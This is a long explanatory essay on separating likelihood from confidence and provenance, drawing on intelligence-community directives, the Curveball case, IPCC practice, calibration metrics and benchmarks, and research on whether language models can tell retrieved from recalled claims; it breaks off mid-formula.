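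Analysts can rate the basis for a judgement separately from stating how likely an event is. This rating is called analytic confidence and is usually low, moderate or high. Under Directive 203, it may depend on the logic and evidence behind the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well the analysts understand the topic. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. They can write "An invasion is likely. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because...", but not "We have moderate confidence that an invasion is likely".

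A model's "85%" corresponds to the likelihood term, not to analytic confidence. Analytic confidence isn't quite a provenance statement either, since "low confidence" names no source that anyone could check. Directive 206, the Intelligence Community's rules on sourcing, covers provenance. Analysts must cite a source whenever they quote it directly or a judgement or confidence level depends on it. They must also keep a record, for at least a year, of any source that might change or vanish, such as a social media post or a phone call. They may list further reading, but not merely to show how much they read.

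These rules now extend to AI. Federal News Network reports that a December 2024 standard tells agencies how to cite public and commercial data, including AI-based services.

Intelligence agencies have had difficulty separating likelihood from confidence. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), the agencies' own college, reviews the history using information up to April 2019. The first version of Directive 203, in 2007, required confidence levels without defining them, so agencies set their own criteria. All of them gave the most weight to source quality, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. The 2015 version lists what confidence may depend on, but still sets no threshold for "low" or "high". Most intelligence products seemed to default to "moderate", much as Army graders had defaulted to B2.

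The paper calls the two ratings "separate but not separable", because poor sources should both lower the confidence level and make the likelihood less extreme. Readers can't tell whether the analyst has already adjusted the likelihood. Suppose an analyst would have said 90% with good sources, but says 80% because the sources are weak, and also reports "low confidence". A reader who then lowers the estimate to 65% because of the low confidence has discounted the same weakness twice.

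Irwin and Mandel reported evidence in 2023 that readers do something like this. Both analysts and non-experts treated probability and confidence as related. A stated confidence level changed people's probability estimates more than it changed the width of the ranges they put around them, though in principle it should mainly have affected the width.

The Defense Intelligence Agency once tried a format even closer to "85%, from two agency pages". Marchio recounts in *If the Weatherman Can* that Samuel Wilson, who directed the agency in the 1970s, wondered why analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. In 1976, according to the National Intelligence University, the agency experimented with a percentage for the probability that a judgement was valid and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the source material. It then dropped the experiment. Some later reports kept the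 percentages and noted that they took the strength of the evidence into account, so readers at least knew not to discount them again for weak evidence.

### What hidden provenance cost in Iraq

In an October 2002 estimate, US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes and, in some areas, expanding them. The National Intelligence University lists this estimate among those that used confidence language without explaining it. The estimate also claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons.

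Nearly all the evidence for the laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. He had talked to German intelligence, which passed on summaries to the Americans but wouldn't let them question him. When Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the United Nations in February 2003, he described Curveball as an eyewitness, a chemical engineer who had supervised one of the facilities. No such laboratories turned up after the invasion. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that Curveball was a fabricator, and in 2011 he publicly admitted he had lied.

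Powell did give a provenance statement, in which he described the main source and mentioned three others who supported the story. This probably made the claim more convincing, because four sources sound like independent confirmation. But the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in 2002 that one of the other three was a fabricator, and the warning had not reached the people who prepared the speech. Counting four sources was about as misleading as counting two agency pages in the food-poisoning example.

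A more complete statement would have been "One defector, whom no American analyst has questioned, supplied nearly all of this, and we know that one of the supporting sources has made things up." Policymakers couldn't have learned this from "high confidence." A likelihood term wouldn't have helped either, because the analysts believed the story and would have chosen a high one.

*From Unreliable Sources* offers a different explanation. It counts the mobile laboratories among the cases in which analysts believed trusted sources' implausible claims without considering how implausible they were. In Admiralty terms, the analysts considered the letter but not the number. That may be right, but they also got Curveball's letter wrong. They treated an untested source as a proven one, and F would have been a fairer grade than A or B.

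Directive 206 now requires the kind of detail that was missing, but only for readers inside the government. Agencies must remove sourcing information from any report before they publish it, because naming an informant could get that person killed. The public therefore sees the likelihood and the confidence level but has to trust that the sources support them. This reason for withholding sources doesn't apply to a chatbot that answers from public web pages.

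### A low-confidence judgement

In January 2025 the CIA changed its public position on the origin of COVID-19. It had said that it didn't have enough information to choose between a natural origin and a laboratory accident. It now judged, with "low confidence", that a research-related origin was "more likely" than a natural one, though both remained plausible. According to press reports, the change came from a fresh analysis of existing intelligence.

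The likelihood part of the statement is very imprecise because "more likely than a natural origin" could mean 51% or 90%, and the CIA did not use a term from the official scale that would have narrowed the range. "Low confidence" means that the evidence is thin, contradictory or hard to interpret, without specifying which of these applies.

The CIA's "low confidence" rating doesn't measure how likely a laboratory leak is, because agencies that reached opposite conclusions used the same rating. By 2023 the Department of Energy also favoured a laboratory origin with low confidence, while four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin with low confidence. Readers who notice only "low confidence" may wrongly think that the CIA considers a leak improbable, while those who notice only "more likely" may wrongly think that it has settled on one.

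The CIA's wording made the mix-up easier by putting both parts in one sentence, which Directive 203 prohibits in analytic reports, though the rule may not have applied to a press statement. The bigger problem, which separate sentences would not have solved, is that the public can't see what evidence the judgement depends on. A reader who later hears about a newly discovered infected animal or a leaked laboratory record can't tell whether the CIA had already considered similar evidence.

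### Can something be 99% likely with low confidence?

The Canadian team argues that the official advice to rate likelihood and confidence independently is mistaken. If an event has a 99% chance of happening, any range around that estimate can't go above 100%. The team argues that so little room for error is incompatible with low confidence. The National Intelligence University makes a similar point with two invented countries. In its view, it is nonsensical to follow "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with "We have low confidence in this judgment".

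The objection assumes that confidence means the width of a range. It could also mean the weight of evidence behind the estimate, which can vary a great deal even at 99%. Suppose that a belief of 0.99 about how often something happens is worth *m* observations. After one contrary case, it becomes

0.99 × *m* / (*m* + 1)

This works in the same way as the earlier calculation with coins.

| What the belief of 0.99 is worth | After one contrary case |
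|---|---|
| 1 observation | 0.50 |
| 10 observations | 0.90 |
| 100 observations | 0.98 |
| 1,000 observations | 0.99 |

So one contrary case nearly halves the first belief and hardly touches the last.

The Canadian team is still right about the range. In the standard statistical model for this problem, the 95% range is about 0.92 to almost 1 for the belief worth one observation, and about 0.98 to 0.995 for the belief worth a thousand. Both ranges are narrow, but most of the first belief's fragility lies in the small chance that it is completely wrong, so a reader who saw only the ranges would think it far more secure than it is.

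The Sylvania example sounds absurd for a different reason, which is that invasions are rare. If the chance of one on a given day is normally 1 in 1,000, raising it to 95% takes evidence that is about 19,000 times as likely to appear if an invasion is coming as if one isn't. One doubtful informant doesn't justify "almost certainly", and evidence strong enough to justify it should give the analyst more than low confidence. But an analyst could sensibly say that Sylvania almost certainly will *not* invade tomorrow, and that there has been no reporting from inside Sylvania for a month. That judgement has a poor basis, because it depends almost entirely on how rare invasions are, and one photograph of tanks at the border could overturn it.

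Language models are often in this second position. A model with no specific evidence might give a 99% probability to the claim that an obscure village has no airport, because hardly any villages have one. The model could usefully add that it found nothing about the village itself. "Low confidence" is a poor way to express that, because many readers will take it to mean a lower probability. A better option, from Directive 203, is to name the developments that would change the judgement. Readers are unlikely to misread "Almost certainly no invasion tomorrow, but we have no recent reporting, and troop movements near the border would change our view."

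### How the climate panel does it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, separates the two slightly differently. Under its 2010 guidance note, which it followed in its sixth assessment (2021–2023), IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement between studies and experts as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose a confidence level, from very low to very high. The guidance distinguishes this level from probability, which has its own scale, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%).

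Rating evidence and agreement separately helps distinguish situations that would otherwise share the label "moderate confidence." Thirty good studies that contradict one another provide robust evidence with low agreement, while the two agency pages on food poisoning had high agreement but limited evidence.

The panel generally gives a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high, so it mostly avoids the problem of a likely event with low confidence. For example, for a scenario with very high emissions, the sixth assessment gives 0.63 to 1.01 metres as the likely range of sea level rise by 2100. It adds that a rise approaching 2 metres "cannot be ruled out", because scientists don't understand ice sheets well enough. It marks that statement as low confidence and gives no probability.

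This prevents readers from mistaking a poorly supported number for a well-supported one, but it withholds a number where some of them need one most. An engineer choosing the height of a sea wall must weigh the cost of building higher against the chance of a 2-metre rise, so they have to assume some probability for it. The panel could probably make a better guess than the engineer can.

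## How well do models' stated probabilities match how often they are right?

On short questions that they can mostly answer, the best models tested in 2026 gave confidence numbers within several percentage points of their accuracy. On very hard questions, some of the same models were often wrong when they were nearly certain. Researchers measure this by asking a model many questions with known answers and having it state a probability with each answer. The results depend heavily on which questions they ask, and somewhat on how they score the numbers.

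### Scoring the numbers

Suppose a model answers ten questions with 90% confidence in each answer and gets seven right. Its average confidence is 0.90 and its accuracy is 0.70, so its calibration gap is 0.20. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this average, for example if a model is overconfident about history and underconfident about arithmetic. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the problem by sorting answers into bins according to their stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and measuring the gap in each bin:

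ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

All ten answers at 90% fall into one bin, so the ECE is also 0.20. But the choice of bins can change the ECE a lot. If five answers marked 81% are all correct and only two of five marked 89% are, putting all ten in one bin gives an ECE of 0.15, while putting each group in its own bin gives 0.34.

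The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It needs no bins, and lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, each right answer adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, so the ten answers score (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10, or 0.25. If the model had marked every answer 70%, it would have scored 0.21 and had no calibration gap.

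Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence number than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the numbers don't separate right answers from wrong ones, and a score of 1 means every right answer has a higher number than every wrong one.

| Confidence numbers for ten answers, seven of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
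|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 100% for five right answers, 40% for the other two right answers and the three wrong ones | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 99% for right answers, 95% for wrong ones | 0.28 | 0.27 | 1 |

For a model that gives every answer the same confidence *p* and is right a share *a* of the time, the Brier score is

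*a*(1 − *a*) + (*p* − *a*)²

The first part (0.21 in the example) depends only on accuracy, and the second (0.04) is the square of the calibration gap. The model gets its lowest expected score by stating its true accuracy. However, a model can also lower its Brier score by getting more answers right, so the score does not measure calibration alone.

### Three signals that can disagree

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its words, from how consistently it answers, or from the confidence number it writes.

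A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so an answer can get a low probability just because it is long. For example, twelve tokens at 0.95 each give 0.95¹², or about 0.54. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a common correction, which is to take the nth root of the probability of an n-token answer. In this example, taking the twelfth root gives 0.95 again.

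To measure agreement, researchers ask a model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and count how often the answers match. If 19 of 20 answers put food poisoning at 48 million cases a year, agreement is 95%.

Unlike the other two measures, the written number is part of the model's text. The model produces "85%" token by token, as it did the answer, and this process doesn't guarantee that the number will equal either of the other measures.

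One reason for disagreement is wording. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of writing "48 million", a 30% chance of "about 48 million", a 15% chance of "roughly 48 million" and a 5% chance of giving another figure. The most likely wording has a probability of only 50%, although 95% of the answers would give the same figure.

Samples can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. A model asked how many Americans get food poisoning might sometimes answer 48 million and sometimes about 10 million, a newer figure that covers six pathogens. Each answer could be right for one reading of the question. Samples can also agree on a wrong answer, since a mistake that is widespread in the training text will probably appear in every sample.

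According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, the token probabilities of models trained only to predict text are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the later training that turns these models into assistants makes calibration worse even when accuracy improves. OpenAI documented this for GPT-4, a model from 2023. After that later training, the confidence number a model writes is sometimes better calibrated than its token probabilities, and further training can improve the written number. Assistants are also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

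### ConfidenceBench

In a July 2026 test of written numbers, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same 200 multiple-choice questions. There were 50 questions of each of four kinds:

- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table.
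- Calculations in which a small slip leads to a plausible wrong answer.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter book.
- Unknowable facts, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on a certain day.

One of the researchers wrote all the questions without help from a model, and the team keeps them private so they don't end up in training data. Each model had to choose one of four options and rate its confidence in that choice with a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt explained that 100 meant complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess. The models answered the whole set three times.

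The team's baseline was a Brier score of 0.1875, the expected score for someone who guesses at random and always says 25%. Ten of the fifteen models beat it, but Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did not. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question did about as well as the best models.

The last column of this table, calculated from the accuracy figures, gives the Brier score each model would have received if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

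| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score from stating its accuracy every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
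| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The random-guessing baseline is hard for models of middling accuracy to beat. A model that is right half the time and always gives 50% as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score of 0.25 is worse than the random guesser's. The last column is a fairer comparison. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave useful numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as if it had repeated a single figure, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. Nearly all its numbers were either close to 25% or between 80 and 100%, and they had little relation to whether it was right.

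ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, which they take to be Claude Opus 4.6. The gap in accuracy is nearly seven points, but the two models' Brier scores are the same to three decimal places and vary by more than that from run to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are stronger evidence that accuracy and calibration can come apart. They were almost equally accurate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error was twice as large.

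The volunteer's score is more impressive than the ranking suggests. The volunteer was less accurate than either of the top two models but matched their Brier scores by knowing better which answers to doubt. However, this was only one person, who had a search engine.

Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. More reasoning before answering also seemed to help, since GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting and about 0.12 at the standard and high settings. Newer models weren't always better, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models.

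Small differences in these scores mean little, because with 200 questions in ten bins, chance alone could give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.04 or 0.05. The volunteer's 0.053 is therefore close to the best anyone could expect. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because the team scored each one as a random guess at 25%. Some models, mostly from OpenAI and the Gemini 2.5 family, often declined to quote from copyrighted books, and GPT-5 Nano refused nearly a fifth of the time.

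### Very hard questions

The same models look far worse on harder material. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard covers 2,500 expert-level questions on dozens of subjects, a set Scale built with the Center for AI Safety. Models give a final answer and a confidence estimate. The leaderboard reports a calibration error in percentage points. This measure is similar to ECE but takes the square root of the average squared gap, so large gaps count for more.

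In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 34% of the time on *Humanity's Last Exam*, with a calibration error of 46 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 46% of the time, with an error of 50, according to an encyclopedia article on the test. A model that was right 34% of the time and always stated 80% confidence would have an error of 46 points. On ConfidenceBench, Claude's error was about 7 points and Gemini's was about 9. The two tests use different formulas, but that can't plausibly explain such a large difference.

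By late 2026, the top model on the leaderboard had reached 55% accuracy, with a calibration error of 39 percentage points. The second- and third-place models were both right about 46% of the time, but one had a calibration error of 20 points and the other 51. If each had stated the same confidence for every answer, it would have been about 67% for the model with the lower error and 97% for the other. A user could therefore learn something from the lower-error model's expressed doubts, but almost nothing from the other model's.

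In early 2025, when the test was new, models typically got less than 10% of the questions right and had errors above 80. The drop since then doesn't prove that models have become better at judging their own answers. A model that always gives 90% confidence has an error of 85 when it is right 5% of the time and 35 when it is right 55% of the time.

The test also exaggerates overconfidence because of how its makers chose the questions. They considered only questions that several leading models had failed or, for multiple choice, had answered no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 answers and gets 100 wrong. On a test of only those 100 questions, it would be 90% confident and never right. The newest models weren't used to screen the questions, but they probably make some of the same mistakes as the older models that were.

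Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, because they can cause a confident, correct answer to be marked wrong. In 2025 an outside review by FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The organisers have since revised the test. Neither problem explains why two equally accurate models had calibration errors of 20 and 51 on the same leaderboard.

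### What developers report

Developers seldom publish calibration figures for new models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no measure of calibration. This is partly habit, because most of the benchmarks already mark each answer right or wrong, and a developer would only need to ask the model for a probability as well.

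Some developers report how often a model declines to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released that September, includes a test in which models answer factual questions on 41 topics without web search. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57, close to its predecessor Mythos 5 and ahead of Anthropic's other models. It declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

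Under these rules, a model should answer whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. The choice to answer or decline therefore works as a confidence number with only two levels. The average score does not show how well a model makes that choice. A model could get 0.57 by answering 57% of the questions, all correctly, and declining the rest, or by answering everything and being right 78.5% of the time. A reader could trust any answer from the first model, but would need some other way to find the second model's mistakes.

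### Does "I think" stand for a stable level of confidence?

Most chatbot answers express doubt in words rather than numbers. A model might use "I think" differently from people but still consistently, and a developer could then work out what the phrase means for that model and tell users. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models are this consistent, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

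Liu and Cohan instructed the models to answer briefly and to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence when uncertain. For each sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and had another model check how many contradicted it. If 3 out of 20 did, the confidence was 85%. They defined the meaning of "I think", for a given model and set of questions, as the average confidence of the sentences that contained it. They counted having no hedge as one more phrase.

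Within one set of questions, a phrase's average was a fair guide to new sentences that used it, with a typical error of 11 percentage points for GPT-5. When Liu and Cohan applied the average from one set of questions to another, GPT-5's error rose to 26 points. The error rose for all 13 models, though only from 8 to 12 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Much of the shift seems to depend on how hard the questions are for the model. For most of the models, the same phrase went with higher confidence on question sets that the model answered more accurately. So "I think" might mean 90% in an easy quiz and 60% in a hard one, and a reader who doesn't know how hard the question is for the model can't tell which. A tool that gives each phrase one fixed score, as the hedge converter built by Tao and colleagues does, can't reflect this difference.

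The phrases also differed little in the average confidence they went with, even though the models' confidence in individual sentences usually ranged from 0 to 1 within a set of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's phrases were among the most stable, probably in part because they were also among the least distinct. If "possibly" and "I'm fairly sure" both go with about the same confidence, the confidence each one implies won't be far off on a new task, but the reader learns little from which one the model chose.

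Most models ranked phrases in much the same order from task to task mainly when unhedged sentences were included. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between rankings was 0.88 with those sentences and 0.27 without them, where 1 means the same order every time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. For these models, a reader can learn more from whether a sentence is hedged than from which hedge it uses. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was an exception and kept its order without the unhedged sentences.

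Telling the models that they were good at judging their own uncertainty made the phrases even less distinct, although the same instruction had made hedges match human usage better in earlier work.

These results measure whether samples agree with each other, not whether they are correct. A phrase could have a stable meaning in this study and still accompany many wrong answers if the model repeated the same mistakes each time.

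### Unfamiliar subjects

A model can have a good overall calibration score and still be badly calibrated on a particular subject. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in every answer. It gets 72 of 80 familiar questions right, and 8 of 20 unfamiliar ones. Overall, it is right 80% of the time, so its calibration looks perfect. But it is right on only 40% of the unfamiliar questions, so it is overconfident on them by 40 percentage points.

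Models' stated probabilities are fairly accurate when they obviously can't know the answer. On ConfidenceBench's unknowable questions, the better models usually gave 25%, the chance that a random guess is right. They were right more often than that, so they were slightly underconfident. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was badly overconfident on spatial puzzles and word lookup, was a little underconfident on these questions.

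Hard questions are more dangerous when they look ordinary. A request for the fifth word of a chapter looks no harder than a request for the first line of a famous novel, and a model can answer either fluently. The expert questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* also have definite answers and resemble questions that models handle well, which may be why models are so much more overconfident on them than on questions about kiosks in Madrid.

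Calibration is also harder to check in research, because there is no answer key for new ideas. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which found the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" after an exercise with teams of biologists. For example, it overestimated how new a small variation on existing work was. This was the graders' opinion rather than a score, but researchers might well ask a model to make this kind of judgement.

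Anyone who relies on a model's numbers in a specialist field therefore needs a test from that field. A few dozen questions won't give a precise result. With 50 questions, the number in each ConfidenceBench group, a well-calibrated model that is right about 70% of the time could easily appear 10 points too confident by chance. But 50 questions would reveal a gap of 40 points.

### Long answers with many claims

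Nearly all these results come from questions with one short answer. But people often ask chatbots for explanations, summaries and reports, where it isn't clear what a confidence number should refer to. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider this an open research problem, because neither the model's confidence nor the correctness of the answer has an agreed definition.

An answer about food poisoning might make ten claims, nine of them right, and end with "90% confident." If the number means the share of claims that are right, it is exactly right. If it means the probability that the whole answer is right, the model gave 90% to something false. If it means the probability that the main conclusion is right, whether that conclusion holds depends on which claim is wrong. A mistaken date for a CDC web page matters much less than a mistaken total.

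One remedy is to give each claim its own number and grade the claims separately, but the result then depends on how the grader divides the answer into claims. Suppose an answer has four difficult claims, each marked 90%, and only two are right. The calibration gap is 0.40. If the grader also counts six trivial claims, such as that the CDC is an American agency, and the model correctly marks each of them 100%, the gap for the answer falls to 0.16, even though the model is no better at judging the difficult claims.

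Errors in one answer also tend to occur together. A model that picks the wrong study may get its authors, year, method and result wrong, so ten claims from one answer are much weaker evidence about calibration than ten answers to separate questions. Similarly, in a chain of reasoning, an overconfident mistake in an early step can make every later step wrong, and a confidence number attached only to the conclusion doesn't show which steps are doubtful.

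Agreement is also harder to measure in long reports. Liu and Cohan's method lowers the confidence in a sentence only when other samples contradict it, which works when every sample answers the same short question. In a long report, a model might invent a detail, such as a survey of 3,000 households, that appears in only one sample. The other samples don't contradict the survey because they never mention it, so the invented detail would get full confidence. Counting only the samples that repeat a claim would catch it, but would also lower confidence in true details that most samples left out.

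## Can a model tell whether it looked a claim up or recalled it?

When a chatbot writes "I looked this up", the statement can come from the software around the model, which logs the searches it runs and the pages it fetches, or from the model, which writes it the same way it writes the rest of the answer. The log is a reliable record of what the software fetched, but it doesn't show whether the model used any of it in the answer. The model may also be wrong when it states where its answer came from.

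Suppose a chatbot fetches the CDC page on food poisoning and answers that 48 million Americans get sick from it each year. The model could probably have given that figure without the page, and the log would look the same if it had ignored the page. Checking that the page supports the claim wouldn't show whether the model used the page or its memory, because the page would support the figure either way.

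### Changing the page

Researchers can test whether a model used a source by altering the source and asking again. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) had six open-weight models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, answer questions from retrieved passages and cite them. The researchers then replaced a value in the passages with a false one, such as 1962 instead of 1982. If the model still answered 1982, they counted the claim as recalled.

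By this test, each model had recalled between 1.2% and 15.7% of its claims. Larger models in the same family generally recalled more. All but the two smallest models attached citations to at least 89% of their recalled claims, about as often as to their other claims, so readers could learn almost nothing from a citation about whether a claim came from the passages.

An automatic check of whether the passages supported each claim did no better than chance at identifying the claims the model had recalled. This was partly because the checker was weak, since the altered passages contradicted those claims and a good checker should have caught them. But in ordinary use, when a passage agrees with the model's memory, even a perfect check of support couldn't show which one the claim came from.

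The percentages also depend on how implausible the false value is. For the largest model, the share of recalled claims was 8.5% when the researchers shifted a year by 2 to 5 years, and 17.6% when they shifted it by 120 to 200. A model may use a page and still reject an absurd date on it, so the test partly measures resistance to implausible pages. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model's answer included the page's value, the value it recalled and an objection that the source seemed wrong, which is close to an ideal provenance statement.

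A developer can't assume that a model recalled a claim just because it could have produced the answer without the passages. One model could produce 220 of the tested values without passages, but it followed the altered passage on 191 of them. Abbas and colleagues also looked for signals that would identify recalled claims without a second run. The best signals compared the model's probabilities with and without the passages. They mostly detected whether the model could recall a value rather than whether it had, and they were too inaccurate to justify flagging claims for readers.

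### Signs inside the model

Anyone with access to a model's weights can also examine its internal activations while it answers. Researchers often do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from the activations.

In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) gave small models false statements, such as that Elvis Presley was a citizen of Japan, and had them complete a sentence about the same fact. The answer "Japan" came from the prompt, and "the USA" from the weights. Probes predicted which source the model would use with up to 87% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

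Those prompts all contained a contradiction, so the probes may have detected how a model handles conflict rather than where its answer came from. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided this by making only one source available at a time. They removed a name from the passage if the model could already supply it, and left it in otherwise. Their probes scored up to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the passages scored about 0.66, so differences in wording explain some of the probes' success but not most of it.

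This design leaves out the common case where both the page and the weights contain the answer. A probe that detects whether the answer is on the page would therefore do as well in the experiment as one that detects whether the model used the page. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) raises the related problem that researchers may be able to predict a model's choice of source from a pattern in its activations, and change the choice by altering that pattern, even if the unaltered model doesn't use the pattern to choose.

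### Asking the model

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, had four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters read a one-sentence document, answer a question, and then report whether the answer came from the document or their own knowledge. After reading "The capital of France is Paris", the models answered "Paris" and credited the document. After reading a sentence about snow, they gave the same answer but credited their own knowledge. In nearly every condition, at least 92% of runs went as expected.

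A model could produce these reports by rereading the document to see whether it contains the answer. To test this, the researchers deleted or replaced the model's stored version of the document after it had answered but before they asked about the source. The report never changed. They then replaced the internal state left by the question and answer with the state from a run with a different document. Every report now matched the other run, though the words of the conversation had not changed.

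So the reports depended on traces of how the model had processed the question, and weren't just made up afterwards from the visible text. They could still be inaccurate. A model given a document containing "The capital of France is Paris" could almost certainly have recalled the fact without it, and the trace may show only that a suitable document was available. Afendulev and colleagues used short documents and simple facts, and did not test how reliable the reports would be with ordinary search results.

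Long conversations seem to make the task harder. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open-weight models a series of word pairs. The prompt supplied the second word in some pairs, and the model had to invent it in others. When asked about each pair immediately, the models always recognised the words they had invented. When asked after a whole block of pairs, they recognised only 48% of their own words and 66% of the supplied ones, where guessing would give 50%. After the delay, their confidence ratings were no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The newest of these models, from the Llama 4 family, is well behind current ones, but any chatbot that mistook its own earlier guess for something the user supplied would cite the wrong source for it.

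### Naming the training document

A recalled claim would be easier to check if the model could name the document it learned the claim from, but ordinary models do this badly. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which models invented 86% to 91% of the references they gave from memory.

Developers can train for this ability. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes an early method that put an identifier in each training document and then taught the model to cite them. The method worked when the developers also added varied versions of the training data.

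Huang and colleagues extended the idea to Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers. Putting each document's title at its end helped the model cite text it had memorised word for word, but rarely helped with paraphrased facts. They then generated extra training examples, some going from a title to the document's facts and others from a fact to the document's title. This raised the share of correct citations on every task, by up to 30 percentage points. The model could still cite the wrong document, but it couldn't invent one because it could choose only from real titles.

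For long answers, the researchers counted a citation as correct if the document supported the claim, which doesn't show that the model learned the claim there. Their test with fictional documents is more convincing because the documents were written after the original model's training had ended, so the model could hardly have learned their contents anywhere else. But a figure like 48 million, which hundreds of pages repeat, may have no single training source.

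Another approach is to search the training text from outside the model. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) ranks documents by how well they support a model's answer, but the best match may not be the document that produced it. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) lists as an open problem how to turn estimates of training influence into proper references.

### Does a model keep track of how much evidence it has?

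A statement of where a claim came from should also indicate how much evidence there is for it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used coin tosses to measure how much evidence models act as if they have.

The researchers tested nine open-weight models of 8 to 397 billion parameters. A model saw the evidence either as a record, which listed every toss in order, or as a summary, which gave the number of heads and tails. The two are equivalent for an ideal reasoner. The researchers asked the model how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or, in a separate version, how likely the next toss was to land heads. They then added 16 new tosses, a quarter or three-quarters of them heads, and asked again.

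Suppose the old evidence is 32 heads in 64 tosses. Laplace's rule gives 33/66, or 0.50. Twelve heads in 16 new tosses should raise this to 45/82, or 0.55, and four heads should lower it to 37/82, or 0.45. A model whose estimate swings further is treating the old evidence as fewer than 64 tosses. To turn this into a number, the researchers varied the shares of heads and fitted

new estimate = *c* + *a* × (old share of heads) + *S* × (new share of heads)

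weight = 16 × *a* / *S*

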